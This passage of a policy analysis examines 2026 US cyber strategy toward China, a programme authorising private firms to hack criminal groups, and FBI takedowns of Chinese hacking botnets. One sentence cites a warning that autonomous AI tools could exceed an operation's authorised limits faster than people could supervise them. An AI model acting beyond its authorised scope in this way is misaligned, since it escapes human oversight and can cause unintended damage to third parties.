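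Harding suggested that omitting China "may be a deliberate decision" ahead of important meetings between Trump and Xi. Trump was then planning the trip to Beijing he made in May. Diplomatic caution would not by itself explain why Russia and North Korea are missing too, although a list of adversaries without China would have drawn attention to its absence.

Brevity is another possible explanation for the omission, but a weak one, since only a single word was left out and the White House included cryptocurrency and free speech. Cairncross called the document a high-level statement of intent, with actions to follow. In *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China, Iran, and the Threats*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren accepted that a strategy need not include a detailed assessment of threats. But he pointed out that the law requires the national cyber director to send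 Congress a report on those threats every year, and that the administration did not appear to have done so.

Ferren thought the administration had misplaced its priorities. Cybercrime is the only threat the strategy discusses in any detail, and he believed Trump saw hackers as a problem that American power could easily solve once policymakers unleashed it. In his view, this ignores China's rise as a peer in cyberspace. Sophie McDowall of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies liked much of the strategy but also objected to its silence on China and Russia. "Shaping adversary behavior in cyberspace requires identifying who the adversary is," she wrote in The Cipher Brief's *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Is a Strong Playbook* (2026).

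Diplomatic caution is the most convincing explanation for why the strategy leaves China out. Officials had spoken freely about Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon in 2025, so they had not forgotten China. The strategy also contains passages that closely fit China, including a promise to outcompete sellers of "low cost" AI that has censorship built in. The evidence is circumstantial, however. Caution is also compatible with the explanation that the White House was preoccupied with fraud, which would have made it easier to leave China out.

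### What it promises on AI

In the fifth pillar, on emerging technologies, the White House promises to secure "the data, infrastructure, and models that underpin U.S. leadership in AI", including data centres. The theft of a leading American model would break that promise. But the strategy sets no security standard for AI companies and does not specify what the government would do to a state that stole a model.

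Pia Hüsch, a researcher at RUSI, wrote that any American government should want to secure its AI technology, but that without detailed plans the promises amounted to a wish list. Uren also wondered how the administration meant to fulfil them, and thought attacking the country's own companies was an odd way to try to win an AI race. A week before he wrote, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic, a leading American AI company, a supply chain risk after a public dispute over how its technology could be used.

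### From telecom hackers to criminals

The administration had once considered a broader role for companies. In December 2025, several people described a draft of the strategy to Bloomberg News, whose story Insurance Journal published as *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025). The draft called for unleashing private businesses as the government moved to punish foreign adversaries who breach critical infrastructure and telecommunications networks, or who cripple companies with ransomware. The reference to telecommunications closely fits Salt Typhoon, but the final strategy's sentence about unleashing companies mentions only "adversary networks".

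Cairncross narrowed the idea further shortly after the release, when he denied that he wanted companies to take part in "a cyber offensive campaign" (Defense One, 2026). He described companies passing information and capabilities to the government, which would respond. He also told companies that defending against the Chinese, Russians or Iranians was "the United States government's job", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *U.S. Cyber Strategy Aims to Reset Adversaries’ Risk Calculus Amid Iran Threats*. Some executives nevertheless predicted in April that the government would eventually hire companies to support its operations.

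On 12 August Trump signed the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It authorises companies to carry out operations themselves, but only against criminal organisations. Cairncross had described a more limited role for companies in March. The National Coordination Center, which grew out of a January 2025 order on immigration enforcement, runs the programme. The center has two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security.

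### How a company gets permission to hack

To decide whether a company qualifies, officials check its technical skill, its record in cyber operations, the security of its premises and the background of its staff. The company then signs a contract with one of the two departments, which may require a bond of at least $1 million. The company loses this money if it breaks the contract. Officials review its place in the programme at least once a year.

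An approved company can collect leads from other businesses and from federal, state and local agencies. A bank, for instance, could share what it knows about a gang robbing its customers. The approved company must disclose these commercial arrangements to the centre. It uses the leads to propose an operation, on a standard form that identifies the target.

Officials then check that the target is a criminal group and that the operation would not interfere with other agencies, including the military and the intelligence services. If an operation is directed at an American, the Justice Department must ensure that it has any court approval it needs. The two executive directors consult each other and review the proposal, and the company may act only after they send it written approval and instructions. The public text leaves much of this procedure to a classified annex.

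The approval can cover two kinds of work. In a "Cyber Surveillance Operation", the company secretly enters a system without its owner's permission to collect information, including information for a later attack. It may manipulate or briefly disrupt the system to get in, as long as it does not intend to cause physical effects or make the equipment less usable. In a "Cyber Effects Operation", it may manipulate, disrupt, degrade or destroy data, computers, networks or physical infrastructure controlled by computers.

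The executive directors cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. The public text does not identify anyone else who could approve one. If a company finds it has exceeded its instructions, such as by hitting a computer in the United States, it must stop and notify the centre immediately.

Because the government approves each operation, this is not strictly hack back. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026) describes companies working under government contract against approved targets. The arrangement also differs from letters of marque, because the public text does not offer companies a share of what they seize.

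### Who is liable when something goes wrong

In March, the Congressional Research Service had listed the questions that made it hard to legislate for private hacking. The memorandum deals fairly well with those about vetting companies and approving targets. It does not settle what liability protection the companies would have or what role insurance would play.

The main legal risk for companies in the US is the federal computer crime law, which exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Trump's memorandum describes the programme in almost the same words, as part of "lawful investigatory, protective, or intelligence operations carried out by Federal law enforcement". ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, notes that the exemption does not mention private companies or require an agency's own employees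 to do the work. A company can therefore argue that it is covered, but no court has ruled on this.

The memorandum also contains no express promise of immunity and no commitment to pay a company's legal costs. eSecurity Planet's *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* says this does not leave companies with all the liability, since contracts and insurance may divide it differently. But a company would have little basis to sue the government under the memorandum, because its final section rules out any enforceable right against the United States.

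The American exception gives no protection abroad. A criminal group may rent its servers from an innocent firm in Germany or Brazil, and a prosecutor there could charge the Americans who broke into them. Under international law, a state is responsible for what private parties do on its instructions, so the German or Brazilian government could also complain to the US government.

Microsoft's Nick Carr, quoted by eSecurity Planet, was most worried about correctly identifying the attacker. "People are regularly and willingly wrong on pretty important incidents," he said. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* (2026) warned that autonomous AI tools could exceed an operation's limits faster than people could supervise them, costing the company its bond or exposing it to lawsuits. Companies outside the programme share technical data with one another and the government to block attacks. Neil Shah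 of Counterpoint Research, quoted in Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability*, thought it would be harmful if that data was later used to disrupt or destroy systems.

Earlier experience suggests that such doubts could keep companies from taking part. James Lewis, who had proposed the "menu of responses" against China in 2024, recalled in RUSI's collection that the Justice Department under Obama had identified a way to approve hacking back, but companies were afraid to use it. He thought private disruption might work against criminals but not against states. Ferren added that companies that joined operations against states could face retaliation.

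The memorandum gave the executive directors 60 days, until 11 October, to write the operating procedures. Four days later, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still preparing the programme and had not settled how it would pay or protect the companies, so operations had probably not begun.

### Whether the companies can pursue state-backed hackers

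A target must be a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against Americans or American interests. It must not belong to a foreign state's institutions or be "wholly operated" under that state's direction. That clearly excludes the MSS and the Chinese military.

The position of their contractors is less clear. A privately owned company that sells hacking services to the MSS is not an institutional part of the government, and the ministry does not wholly direct it if it also works for other customers or steals data without being asked. In March 2025, the Justice Department charged employees of one such Chinese company, i-Soon, which had allegedly carried out some intrusions on its own initiative and then offered the stolen data to state agencies.

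Under the programme, officials are to assume that a group is independent of its government "unless clear intelligence exists" otherwise, so a group remains a legitimate target when the evidence is ambiguous. This makes sense for ransomware gangs, since many have unclear ties to Russian officials and a stricter rule could protect them all. But it also means that an American company could attack a foreign intelligence operation after mistaking it for a gang.

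On a literal reading, the programme could reach some Chinese contractors, because breaking into an American carrier is a crime under US law even when the purpose is espionage. Sichuan Juxinhe would be a doubtful case because the Treasury said only that the MSS had "strong ties" with it, which is less than complete control. Classified intelligence may show a closer relationship.

An operation against such a firm still seems unlikely. The memorandum's stated purpose is to fight fraud and other crime against American citizens, and officials must consider the government's other interests before they approve a target. The programme's annual report goes to the national cyber director and the president's homeland security adviser. Stephen Miller, who became the adviser in January 2025, is also the official who reportedly protected the détente with China.

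### China's mobilisation law

Sixteen days after Trump signed the memorandum, China revised its National Defense Mobilization Law for the first time since 2010, according to Fair Observer. The law governs how the state calls on civilians and their resources for national defence. Fair Observer calls the revision a "similar move" and raises concerns about what it could mean for the Chinese idea of a "people's war" in cyberspace.

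The dates alone do not show that Beijing was responding to Washington. China's legislature normally considers a bill at more than one session, often months apart, so work on the revision had probably begun before August. The MSS also did not need a new law to use private hackers, as the companies named in the telecom case show. The American programme may still do diplomatic harm, because Washington will find it harder to criticise China for using contractors if it openly does something similar.

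### Cuts at CISA and changes at Cyber Command

While the White House was planning for more offence, it was shrinking CISA. Ferren put the agency's staff losses at roughly a third and McDowall at nearly 40 per cent. In March 2026 the agency still had no Senate-confirmed director. According to Ferren, the administration had also cut CISA's international offices and broken up the State Department's cyber bureau, which had coordinated policy with allies.

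McDowall blamed Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, for much of the damage. Noem had also cancelled the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which McDowall considered essential for dealing with companies as a group. The administration was therefore asking companies to help with offensive operations after abolishing one of the main ways it worked with them on defence.

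Government guidance helped carriers hunt for the intruders, and the carriers will need more of it if the hackers return. After the cuts, CISA can still publish guidance, but it has fewer people to investigate breaches or to warn companies that do not know they have been hacked. Harding, who supports a more active offence, considered a stronger CISA part of the same policy because, like Neuberger, she thought weak defences make presidents hesitate to retaliate.

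Cyber Command was being reorganised rather than cut. Its plan, CYBERCOM 2.0, adds one body to manage specialist staff, another for advanced training and a third for innovation. The command gets most of its people from the armed services, and Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, complained that the existing system was "too slow, too fragmented" to counter "threats like Volt Typhoon", according to Fair Observer.

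The reorganisation could eventually give a president more hackers to use against China, but it does not change what they may do or whom they may target. Ferren noted that the command had already struggled to supply enough trained people when the war with Iran added to its work. It also went almost a year without a confirmed leader after Trump fired General Timothy Haugh in April 2025. On 10 March 2026, four days after the strategy came out, the Senate voted 71 to 29 to confirm General Joshua Rudd, a career special operations officer with no direct cyber experience.

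### How far the policy moved against China

The public policy became much more aggressive toward cybercriminals but only slightly more so toward China. The strategy gives officials political support for offensive operations but no new legal powers. Cyber Command could already act against Chinese hackers under the 2018 law if the president made the required finding. The August memorandum creates a new way for private companies to hack lawfully on the government's behalf, but it is designed for use against fraud gangs.

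The executive order that Trump signed alongside the strategy follows the same pattern. Ferren thought its most important provision was a call for trade penalties on countries that harbour cybercriminals. He believed they might change a government's behaviour where indictments, narrow sanctions and cyber operations had not. But he doubted that the administration would impose them, because it had just declined to risk its trade relationship with China over Salt Typhoon.

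The FBI has been more direct about foreign states. On 9 September 2026 it published its first unclassified cyber strategy, which implements the White House strategy. Mondaq's *Declassified* (2026) reports that the FBI commits to countering states' pre-positioning in American infrastructure, and describes a programme of court-authorised tools for remote surveillance and disruption. In that summary, too, the stated concern is sabotage more than spying.

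The best-documented American actions against Chinese hackers in 2026 are the Justice Department's domain seizures of August and October. Officials described the August seizures as offensive, but they took the domains through legal process and did not claim to have attacked systems in China. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the national centre that keeps China's official time. The US government did not confirm this, and most of what the ministry described was espionage.

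It is unclear whether Cyber Command has secretly disrupted the MSS or its contractors. Uren expected the administration to publicise its most impressive operations, since secret ones do little to demonstrate American power. That may be true of operations against Iran and Venezuela, but an administration that wants stable relations with Beijing has good reason not to publicise an attack on Chinese hackers. Trump's own remarks have been conciliatory. His comments after the May summit with Xi "seemed to equate Chinese and U.S. actions in cyberspace", according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

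## What happened after US takedowns of Chinese hacking networks

Any military operations against Chinese state hackers remain secret, so the best evidence of how disruption affects them comes from operations that American courts approved. The FBI has to explain these to a judge, and the Justice Department later publishes much of the paperwork. In December 2023 the FBI disrupted the KV botnet, a network of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon used. In September 2024 it disrupted a much larger network run by Integrity Technology Group. The hackers behind both were still active in 2026.

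### How the KV botnet hid its users

A company can see the internet address a connection comes from, so a Texas utility might block a login attempt from China. Hackers get around this by infecting routers in American homes and small offices and passing their traffic through them. The utility then sees a connection from an ordinary router nearby. A network of infected devices under one operator's control is called a botnet.

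In an affidavit that the Justice Department published, an FBI agent described the KV botnet as hundreds of infected routers that passed encrypted traffic to one another. The hackers could also open a private channel to any one of the routers and work through it. Most were Cisco and Netgear models so old that their makers had stopped issuing security updates. Restarting a router removed the malware, but the owners did not know it was there, and a restarted router could be infected again.

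The FBI asked a federal court in Texas for permission to clean the routers remotely, and it cleaned them using the botnet's own commands. One command made each infected router report its address and the addresses of the machines that controlled it. Routers without the malware could not respond. The FBI then sent commands to the infected routers in the United States to delete the malware and block the channels through which the hackers could reinfect them. An FBI agent promised not to install any software, copy the owners' communications or remove other malware.

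The warrant for the operation covered only routers in the United States, and the FBI asked for just 14 days to carry it out. Restarting a router would undo the new protection. In *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, the Justice Department warned that the cleaned routers remained vulnerable and urged owners to replace them.

### The attempt to rebuild

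Black Lotus Labs, Lumen's research team, watched the hackers respond. Lumen carries a large share of the world's internet traffic, so the team could see the botnet's servers contacting devices. Its report *KV-botnet* dates the first warrant to 6 December 2023. Two days later the operators worked for eight hours without a break, and the next day for nearly ten. In four days they contacted more than 3,000 devices, including about a third of all Netgear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet. The botnet had averaged just over 100 infected devices in a normal month.

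Most of this effort failed. Only about a fifth of the devices were in contact with the hackers' server on more than one day, a share Lumen treated as the reinfection rate. Lumen also blocked traffic to the control servers it found, including a backup that had first contacted an infected router the day before the FBI got its warrant. By the end of January 2024, Lumen could find no new control servers and judged the main part of the botnet "inert".

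A second part, which Lumen called JDY, scanned the internet for possible targets. It went silent for about 15 days, probably because the operators were trying to save the main part, and it shrank from around 1,500 devices to 650. JDY later recovered to more than 1,500 devices while the main part remained largely defunct, according to The Executive Brief's *Volt Typhoon botnet rebounds with 1,500 routers*, a summary of later Lumen research.

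The security company SecurityScorecard also saw Volt Typhoon recover. The group quickly set up new servers, but the company saw no traffic moving through them until September 2024, according to Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024). The takedown could have delayed the group by about nine months, but only if the hackers had no other way to reach their victims.

### Silent Train

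Volt Typhoon had a second relay network, which Lumen's researchers described on 28 October 2026 and named Silent Train. The group began building it before the KV takedown and used it more heavily afterwards. Clubic's *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés* dates the network's beginnings to about November 2023 and the marked rise in its use to after late January 2024. The FBI had therefore destroyed one of at least two networks, and the hackers moved their work to the other. The agent had allowed for this in the affidavit, calling the KV botnet "one form of infrastructure" that the group used.

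Silent Train was harder to find because little of it stayed in place between uses. In a typical session, an operator started from a rented server outside the United States, passed through hacked devices in other countries and exited through a hacked device in the United States. Six devices could separate the operator from the victim. According to Help Net Security, the hackers used the early home and office devices for a single session and then restored them. Sessions averaged about four hours, and Michael Horka, Lumen's lead researcher, said the group could build a new chain "in less than two minutes", as The Vanguard USA (2026) reported.

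Breaking up one of these chains would therefore do the group almost no harm. Cleaning every device it might use would also be much harder than cleaning the KV routers, because the devices span more than 27 classes by Lumen's count, from home routers to corporate firewalls. The FBI had tested its KV commands on each Cisco and Netgear model it found. It had also reached those routers through malware they all shared, whereas the Silent Train operators relied mostly on functions already built into the devices.

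The network had weaknesses. From early 2025 the hackers kept some corporate equipment in service for one to three months, according to Clubic, which gave defenders more time to notice it. Individual devices changed, but each type kept its role. Intelbras modems from Brazil served only as relays abroad, for example, while Netgear Orbi routers served as exits in the United States. Horka told NPR that the search often felt like "a wild goose chase" until his team found a pattern it could recognise automatically (McLaughlin, 2026, *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*).

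The group saved Silent Train for its most sensitive work, including break-ins and the theft of passwords and data. It exploited at least four zero-days, and probably a fifth, in products that companies use to manage many machines from one place. An intruder who controls such a product can reach a company's other machines without breaking into each one. One of these products was Versa Director, which some accounts wrongly connect with Salt Typhoon. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, wrote that the hackers had got into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks, but Lumen's figure of hundreds of notified victims also includes universities and IT firms.

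Lumen's count is probably too low. Horka warned that it "should not be interpreted as a complete census of Volt Typhoon activity", because the chains lasted so briefly. His team also could not always tell whether the hackers had used a known or an unknown flaw. Lumen sells security services, so it benefits from publicity about a dangerous opponent. But researchers at Cisco separately described a group that exploited one of the same flaws and whose infrastructure overlapped considerably with Silent Train. No US agency is known to have taken down the network, although Clubic refers to its "neutralisation".

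### What the KV takedown changed

The takedown may have pushed Volt Typhoon into using the stealthier network, which would fit the increase in Silent Train's use afterward. If so, the FBI deprived the group of a convenient tool but also made it harder to track. Other explanations are also plausible. US and allied agencies had exposed the group's use of hijacked routers in May 2023, which gave it a reason to build a replacement, and Lumen published its own research on the KV botnet during the FBI's operation.

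Another Chinese group, Lilac Typhoon, made a similar change. Horka's *Lilac Typhoon Aboard the Indigo Train* describes how the group's network of hijacked modems and routers, Silverfox, evolved into chains of devices that need no malware. The FBI took down a different network, so Chinese hackers may have been moving towards such chains even without the takedown.

The operation did not remove the hackers from networks they had already entered. A week after the Justice Department announced it, US and allied agencies warned that Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years (Paganini, 2024, *China-linked APT Volt Typhoon remained undetected for years in US infrastructure*). A hacker with a working password for a utility's network can use it again through any relay.

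Later break-ins suggest that the takedown did little lasting damage to Volt Typhoon's access. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, reported that a group it calls Voltzite kept breaking into American electricity, oil and gas companies in 2025. Its chief executive, Robert Lee, called Voltzite "highly correlated" with Volt Typhoon and said it had got "inside the control loop" that runs industrial processes, according to a news story reposted on SoylentNews. If he is right about the link, Volt Typhoon was closer to being able to cause damage two years after the takedown than it would have been with access only to office networks.

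### Integrity Technology Group

Integrity Technology Group is a publicly traded company that sells hacking as a service. According to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*, customers could log in to an online application, choose infected devices and use a menu of commands to attack through them. The infected devices formed a botnet of more than 200,000, including routers, cameras and video recorders in the United States and abroad. The FBI holds the company responsible for the intrusions that security firms attribute to a group called Flax Typhoon.

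In September 2024 the FBI took over the servers that controlled the botnet and sent commands that disabled the malware. The operation was more ambitious than the one against the KV botnet because it reached the company's control system and the FBI had help from foreign partners, including the French authorities. Someone tried and failed to stop it by flooding the FBI's servers with traffic. The Justice Department did not say how many infected devices it had cleaned.

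The company lost a large botnet that it had built up over about four years, and there is no public evidence that the botnet recovered. But in April 2026, CISA and agencies from other countries still listed Flax Typhoon among the groups that use hijacked home and office devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). Dragos also reported that a new group overlapping with Flax Typhoon sought long-term access to industrial engineers' computers in 2025.

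The Treasury's sanctions of January 2025 had even less visible effect. The company rejected the American allegations. It said that month that it had no subsidiaries, business or assets in the United States, according to Zhang (2026). If that is true, there was nothing to freeze. Britain added its own sanctions in December 2025. The company may have lost foreign business, but the sanctions did not stop its hacking work, and its shares still trade in Shanghai.

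Two of its tools remained available. Microscan checked networks for weaknesses, partly through the botnet. It contained more than 1,300 test scripts and had been in use since as early as 2017, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI seizes Integrity Tech tools amid Flax Typhoon advisory*. FishHub helped hackers trick people into opening malicious messages or files, known as phishing, and then installed more malware. The hackers were running it as of March 2026, according to court documents cited in Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026). Zhang adds that a login page, presumably for Microscan, was still reachable in September.

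These facts show that the company kept its tools after the 2024 takedown, but not that it attacked as much as before. The scans that prosecutors described in detail all took place in 2022 and 2023, before the takedown. The targets included a power company in South Carolina, airports in Japan and Poland, and two Taiwanese universities. Only the universities are known to have been breached afterwards. About 20 Taiwanese universities were confirmed victims of FishHub, but the public summaries do not date most of those attacks.

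In October 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania let the FBI seize seven internet domains, the names computers use to find a server. Six of them end in .com or .net, and an American company runs the central registers for those endings, so the FBI did not need to access a computer in China. It had the domains redirected to its own servers, and hacked computers that try to contact them now reach the FBI instead of the hackers.

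Five of the domains delivered FishHub's malware and one led to Microscan. The hackers had used the Microscan domain to keep remote access to the two Taiwanese universities, so if that access still worked, seizing the domain could have cut them off from victims as well as tools. Losing the domains probably did the company little harm, because it can register new ones cheaply and keep its software, though it may have to break into some victims again. The seizure also did not remove malware from infected computers.

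The FBI's Brett Leatherman said that such operations "make it harder for the PRC to target American networks". They very likely do for a while. But the company still had working tools more than a year after it lost its botnet and came under sanctions, which gives little reason to think that these measures persuaded it to stop.

The operations also did not deter other contractors. QTFY, the operation run from a front company in Nanjing, tried to get into the Senate's network in March 2026 and a US election system in June, according to CyberScoop. Both attempts failed. The FBI had been investigating QTFY since at least 2019 but did not seize its domains until August 2026. An early takedown also has a drawback for investigators, because they learn a lot by watching a hacking network and can no longer do so once it is down.

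### What a fair comparison would need

Continued hacking does not show that the takedowns failed, because nobody knows how many break-ins would have happened without them, and the companies that escaped attack do not know it. The KV operators spent at least 19 hours in December 2023 trying to recover old routers when they could have been attacking new targets, which is the kind of loss that persistent engagement aims to cause.

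Comparing the number of known victims before and after a takedown is an unreliable way to measure its effect, because the count also depends on the share of break-ins that investigators detect. Suppose a takedown cuts a group's break-ins from 40 a year to 20, but researchers are now studying the group more closely and detect half of its break-ins instead of a quarter. They will count ten victims in both years, and the takedown will seem to have had no effect. If the hackers instead switch to quieter methods, the count may fall even though the number of break-ins has not.

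A fair test would compare a disrupted group with a similar group that the authorities left alone, over the same period, using a detection method that works equally well on both. It would also require data on how many hours the hackers spent rebuilding and which operations they postponed. Intelligence agencies may have some of this from intercepted messages, but the public does not. Lumen's hundreds of victim notifications date from after it found Silent Train, so there is no earlier figure to compare them with. Even Lilac Typhoon would make a doubtful comparison, because Lumen said that several Chinese groups had used the KV botnet.

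Lumen (2026) reported that IPIdea, a proxy network that it counts as criminal infrastructure, had grown to nearly 112 per cent of its former size less than six months after a disruption. By comparison, the KV takedown worked unusually well, because the main part of the botnet never came back. But Volt Typhoon, which had used the botnet, continued its operations, so the size of a hacking network is a poor guide to what its users can still do.

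The takedowns destroyed particular tools and forced the hackers to spend time, in one case perhaps months, on repairs. They did not end either campaign, and no public evidence shows that they changed what the hackers or their employers wanted. It is unknown whether they reduced the total amount of hacking.

### Why the lessons apply only partly to Salt Typhoon

The telecom intruders relied on carriers' routers and rented servers, not on any known botnet, so an operation like the KV botnet takedown would have had little to clean. Sending commands to carriers' routers would also have been riskier than sending them to old home routers. The FBI had tested its commands to make sure the home routers kept working, but an error on a large carrier's equipment could cut off far more people. The carriers know their own equipment and are better placed to remove the intruders.

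Seizing domains might have achieved more. The security company Silent Push has tracked domains linked to Salt Typhoon, and another firm, Darktrace, found hackers using one of them to control a compromised computer. But the October seizures came after the FBI had traced specific domains to specific tools, and a group can register new domains to replace those it loses.

The contractors also differ. Integrity Technology Group has shareholders and a public reputation, so sanctions give its managers at least some reason to worry. DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* describes Sichuan Juxinhe, which the Treasury sanctioned over the telecom breaches, as a likely front for the MSS with little legitimate business. If that is right, it has less to lose. Timing also matters more in a spying case. Volt Typhoon's footholds are useful to China only if they survive until a crisis, so removing them late can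 still defeat their purpose, whereas removing Salt Typhoon does not recover the wiretap lists it took.

As far as the public record shows, none of these operations attacked computers in China. The KV warrant covered only computers in the United States, and the October seizures relied on American control of domain names. The 2024 operation went furthest, by taking over a Chinese company's control servers, but the department did not say where those servers were. In October 2026, Beijing said publicly that it opposed hacking and accused Washington of double standards. It might respond very differently if Cyber Command wiped the servers of an MSS contractor in Sichuan.

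## Would retaliation deter Chinese espionage?

The FBI's takedowns delayed Chinese hackers and deprived them of equipment, but did not visibly change Beijing's aims. Retaliation is meant to change those aims by convincing Chinese leaders that an operation like Salt Typhoon does them more harm than the intelligence is worth. Retaliation by hacking alone would probably fail, because the intelligence is so valuable and because American hackers would keep spying on China whatever China did. Economic pressure has a slightly better record, although the main precedent, from 2015, is hard to interpret.

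### A worked example

Spying is no longer worthwhile when the chance of retaliation times its harm (*q* × *C*) exceeds the chance of success times the value of the intelligence (*p* × *G*). No intelligence service can measure these quantities exactly, but the invented numbers in this example show how likely and how harmful retaliation would have to be to deter spying.

Suppose the MSS values access to an American carrier at 100 and thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of getting in, so its expected gain is 80. If it sees a 20 per cent chance of US retaliation that would do 50 worth of harm, its expected loss is 10. The table shows how these figures change if the United States makes retaliation certain, halves the chance of success by improving defences, or does both.

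| Invented case | Expected gain (*p* × *G*) | Expected cost (*q* × *C*) | Result for the spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | Gains 70 |
| Certain retaliation | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 1.0 × 50 = 50 | Gains 30 |
| Better defences | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | Gains 30 |
| Certain retaliation and better defences | 0.4 × 100 = 40 | 1.0 × 50 = 50 | Loses 10 |

Neither measure is enough by itself here. If defences did not improve and the chance of retaliation stayed at 20 per cent, retaliation would deter the spying only if it caused harm worth more than 400, over four times the value of the intelligence.

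Harm also deters only if China can avoid it by not spying. Suppose retaliation is certain if China spies, but Beijing sees a 60 per cent chance that American hackers would do the same damage anyway. It then expects 50 units of harm if it spies and 30 if it doesn't, so spying adds only 20. Even with better American defences, the operation would be worth attempting again.

The arguments about retaliation are mostly disagreements over these terms. The avoidable part of *C* is small if the United States will hack China anyway, and *C* itself is small if China can quickly replace whatever American hackers destroy. Weak American networks keep *p* high and also lower *q*, because a president who fears China's reply is less likely to strike. The loss of intelligence sources and the risk of escalation also lower *q*. Supporters of retaliation answer that *q* falls further each time an intrusion goes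 unpunished.

### American spying and China's accusations

The United States also spies through foreign computer networks, as Trump has acknowledged on television, and it does not want to stop. It is "loath to give up any advantages" while it has such dangerous rivals, according to Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, and Jack Snyder, a political scientist, who work together at Columbia University (*Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, 2026). If they are right, Washington has little to offer China in return for restraint.

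The United States and China also have no agreed rule that Salt Typhoon clearly broke. Segal (2022), in *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, told a congressional commission that the two governments differ on the norms of responsible behaviour in cyberspace. The US government itself holds that governments may spy for national security.

Beijing regularly accuses the United States of hacking. In September 2022, a Chinese government computer virus centre and the security company 360 accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research. In April 2025, police in Harbin put three people they described as NSA agents on a wanted list over alleged attacks during the Asian Winter Games.

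China's October 2025 accusation about its national time centre was more detailed. The Ministry of State Security said the NSA had broken into staff phones in 2022 through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service, then used stolen passwords to explore the centre's computers. It said the NSA had used 42 hacking tools, and warned that disrupting the centre could affect communications, finance and power supplies. American officials give much the same warning about Volt Typhoon's footholds.

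Outsiders cannot fully check these claims, and Washington has not confirmed them. The university case is plausible, since the Snowden documents describe similar NSA operations. China's separate claim that the United States made up Volt Typhoon is not plausible, because several companies and the agencies of several countries have documented the group's intrusions. The Wall Street Journal also reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva.

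Chinese leaders say they are already under attack. Whether or not this is true, it would make it harder for Beijing to see an American reprisal as a penalty for spying. Public accusations of hacking also do harm. According to RAND, the two countries began formal cyber talks in 2013, and China broke them off the next year after the United States indicted several Chinese military officers. In 2022, American and Chinese institutes produced a joint book on the subject, Levite, Lu and colleagues' *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*.

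A government that spies can still deter spying by others, however. Countries expel one another's spies while running their own, and the expulsions make some methods harder to use. Washington could tolerate ordinary spying and retaliate only when China crossed a limit, for example by breaking into wiretap systems or collecting the records of a million people. But it would have to announce the limit and obey it when spying on China. American diplomats complained about the scale of the telecom hacks but, as far as is known, did not say what scale would have been acceptable.

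### Weak American networks

Anne Neuberger objects that presidents do not trust American networks to survive an exchange of attacks. In a 2025 lecture at Stanford University, she said that deterrence had failed, according to CISAC, the university's centre for international security. *Former NSC official Neuberger argues for national cyber deterrence strategy* (Beard, 2025) reports that she wanted the government to build "AI-powered defenses" and also invest "more tactically" in offensive capabilities.

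Her objection applies mainly to destructive reprisals. If Cyber Command damaged a Chinese power company, China might use Volt Typhoon's access to damage an American one. But if the NSA copied the call records of Chinese officials, Beijing would be unlikely to respond by cutting off water to an American city, because that could start a war. The US could therefore still carry out milder reprisals despite its poor defences, but destructive ones are the most likely to hurt China enough to deter it.

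Waiting to retaliate until American networks are secure could mean waiting indefinitely. Two years after the telecom breaches became public, the United States still could not confidently say the intruders were gone, according to CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*. An opponent could take the delay as permission. Still, the worked example supports Neuberger on one point. Better defences reduce the expected gain from spying whether or not a president ever retaliates, so a smaller threat is enough to deter it.

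### What an attack gives away

Erica and Shawn Lonergan point out that hidden access is valuable for intelligence, which helps explain why a president might refuse to retaliate even if American networks were secure. Suppose the NSA can secretly read Chinese officials' messages through a phone company's management system. If Cyber Command used the same access to wipe the company's servers, engineers would close the way in and might find the same flaw at other companies. The United States would lose a source just when it most needed to know how Beijing would react.

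One general leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, so he has to weigh a reprisal against the intelligence collection it could jeopardize. Chinese officials can make the same comparison and conclude that he will usually prefer to keep collecting intelligence.

The problem is smaller if the United States attacks something it was not using to collect intelligence, such as a server that Chinese hackers rent in another country, but the hackers can replace a rented server cheaply. Cyber Command could also use a foothold it expected to lose soon because a Chinese company was about to replace its equipment or install an update. The NSA would lose little intelligence, but the timing of the attack would depend on the company's maintenance schedule, and Beijing might not connect the attack with the spying. Sanctions avoid most of these difficulties, as long as the Treasury does not publish evidence that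 reveals a source.

### The size of China's hacking force

Matthew Ferren made the most detailed case against offence in a January 2026 essay for the Council on Foreign Relations. He argued that American hackers would struggle even to reach good targets. China filters traffic at its borders, legally requires companies to secure their networks and increasingly uses its own technology. No "cyber missile" works against every system, so each operation requires long preparation against a specific target.

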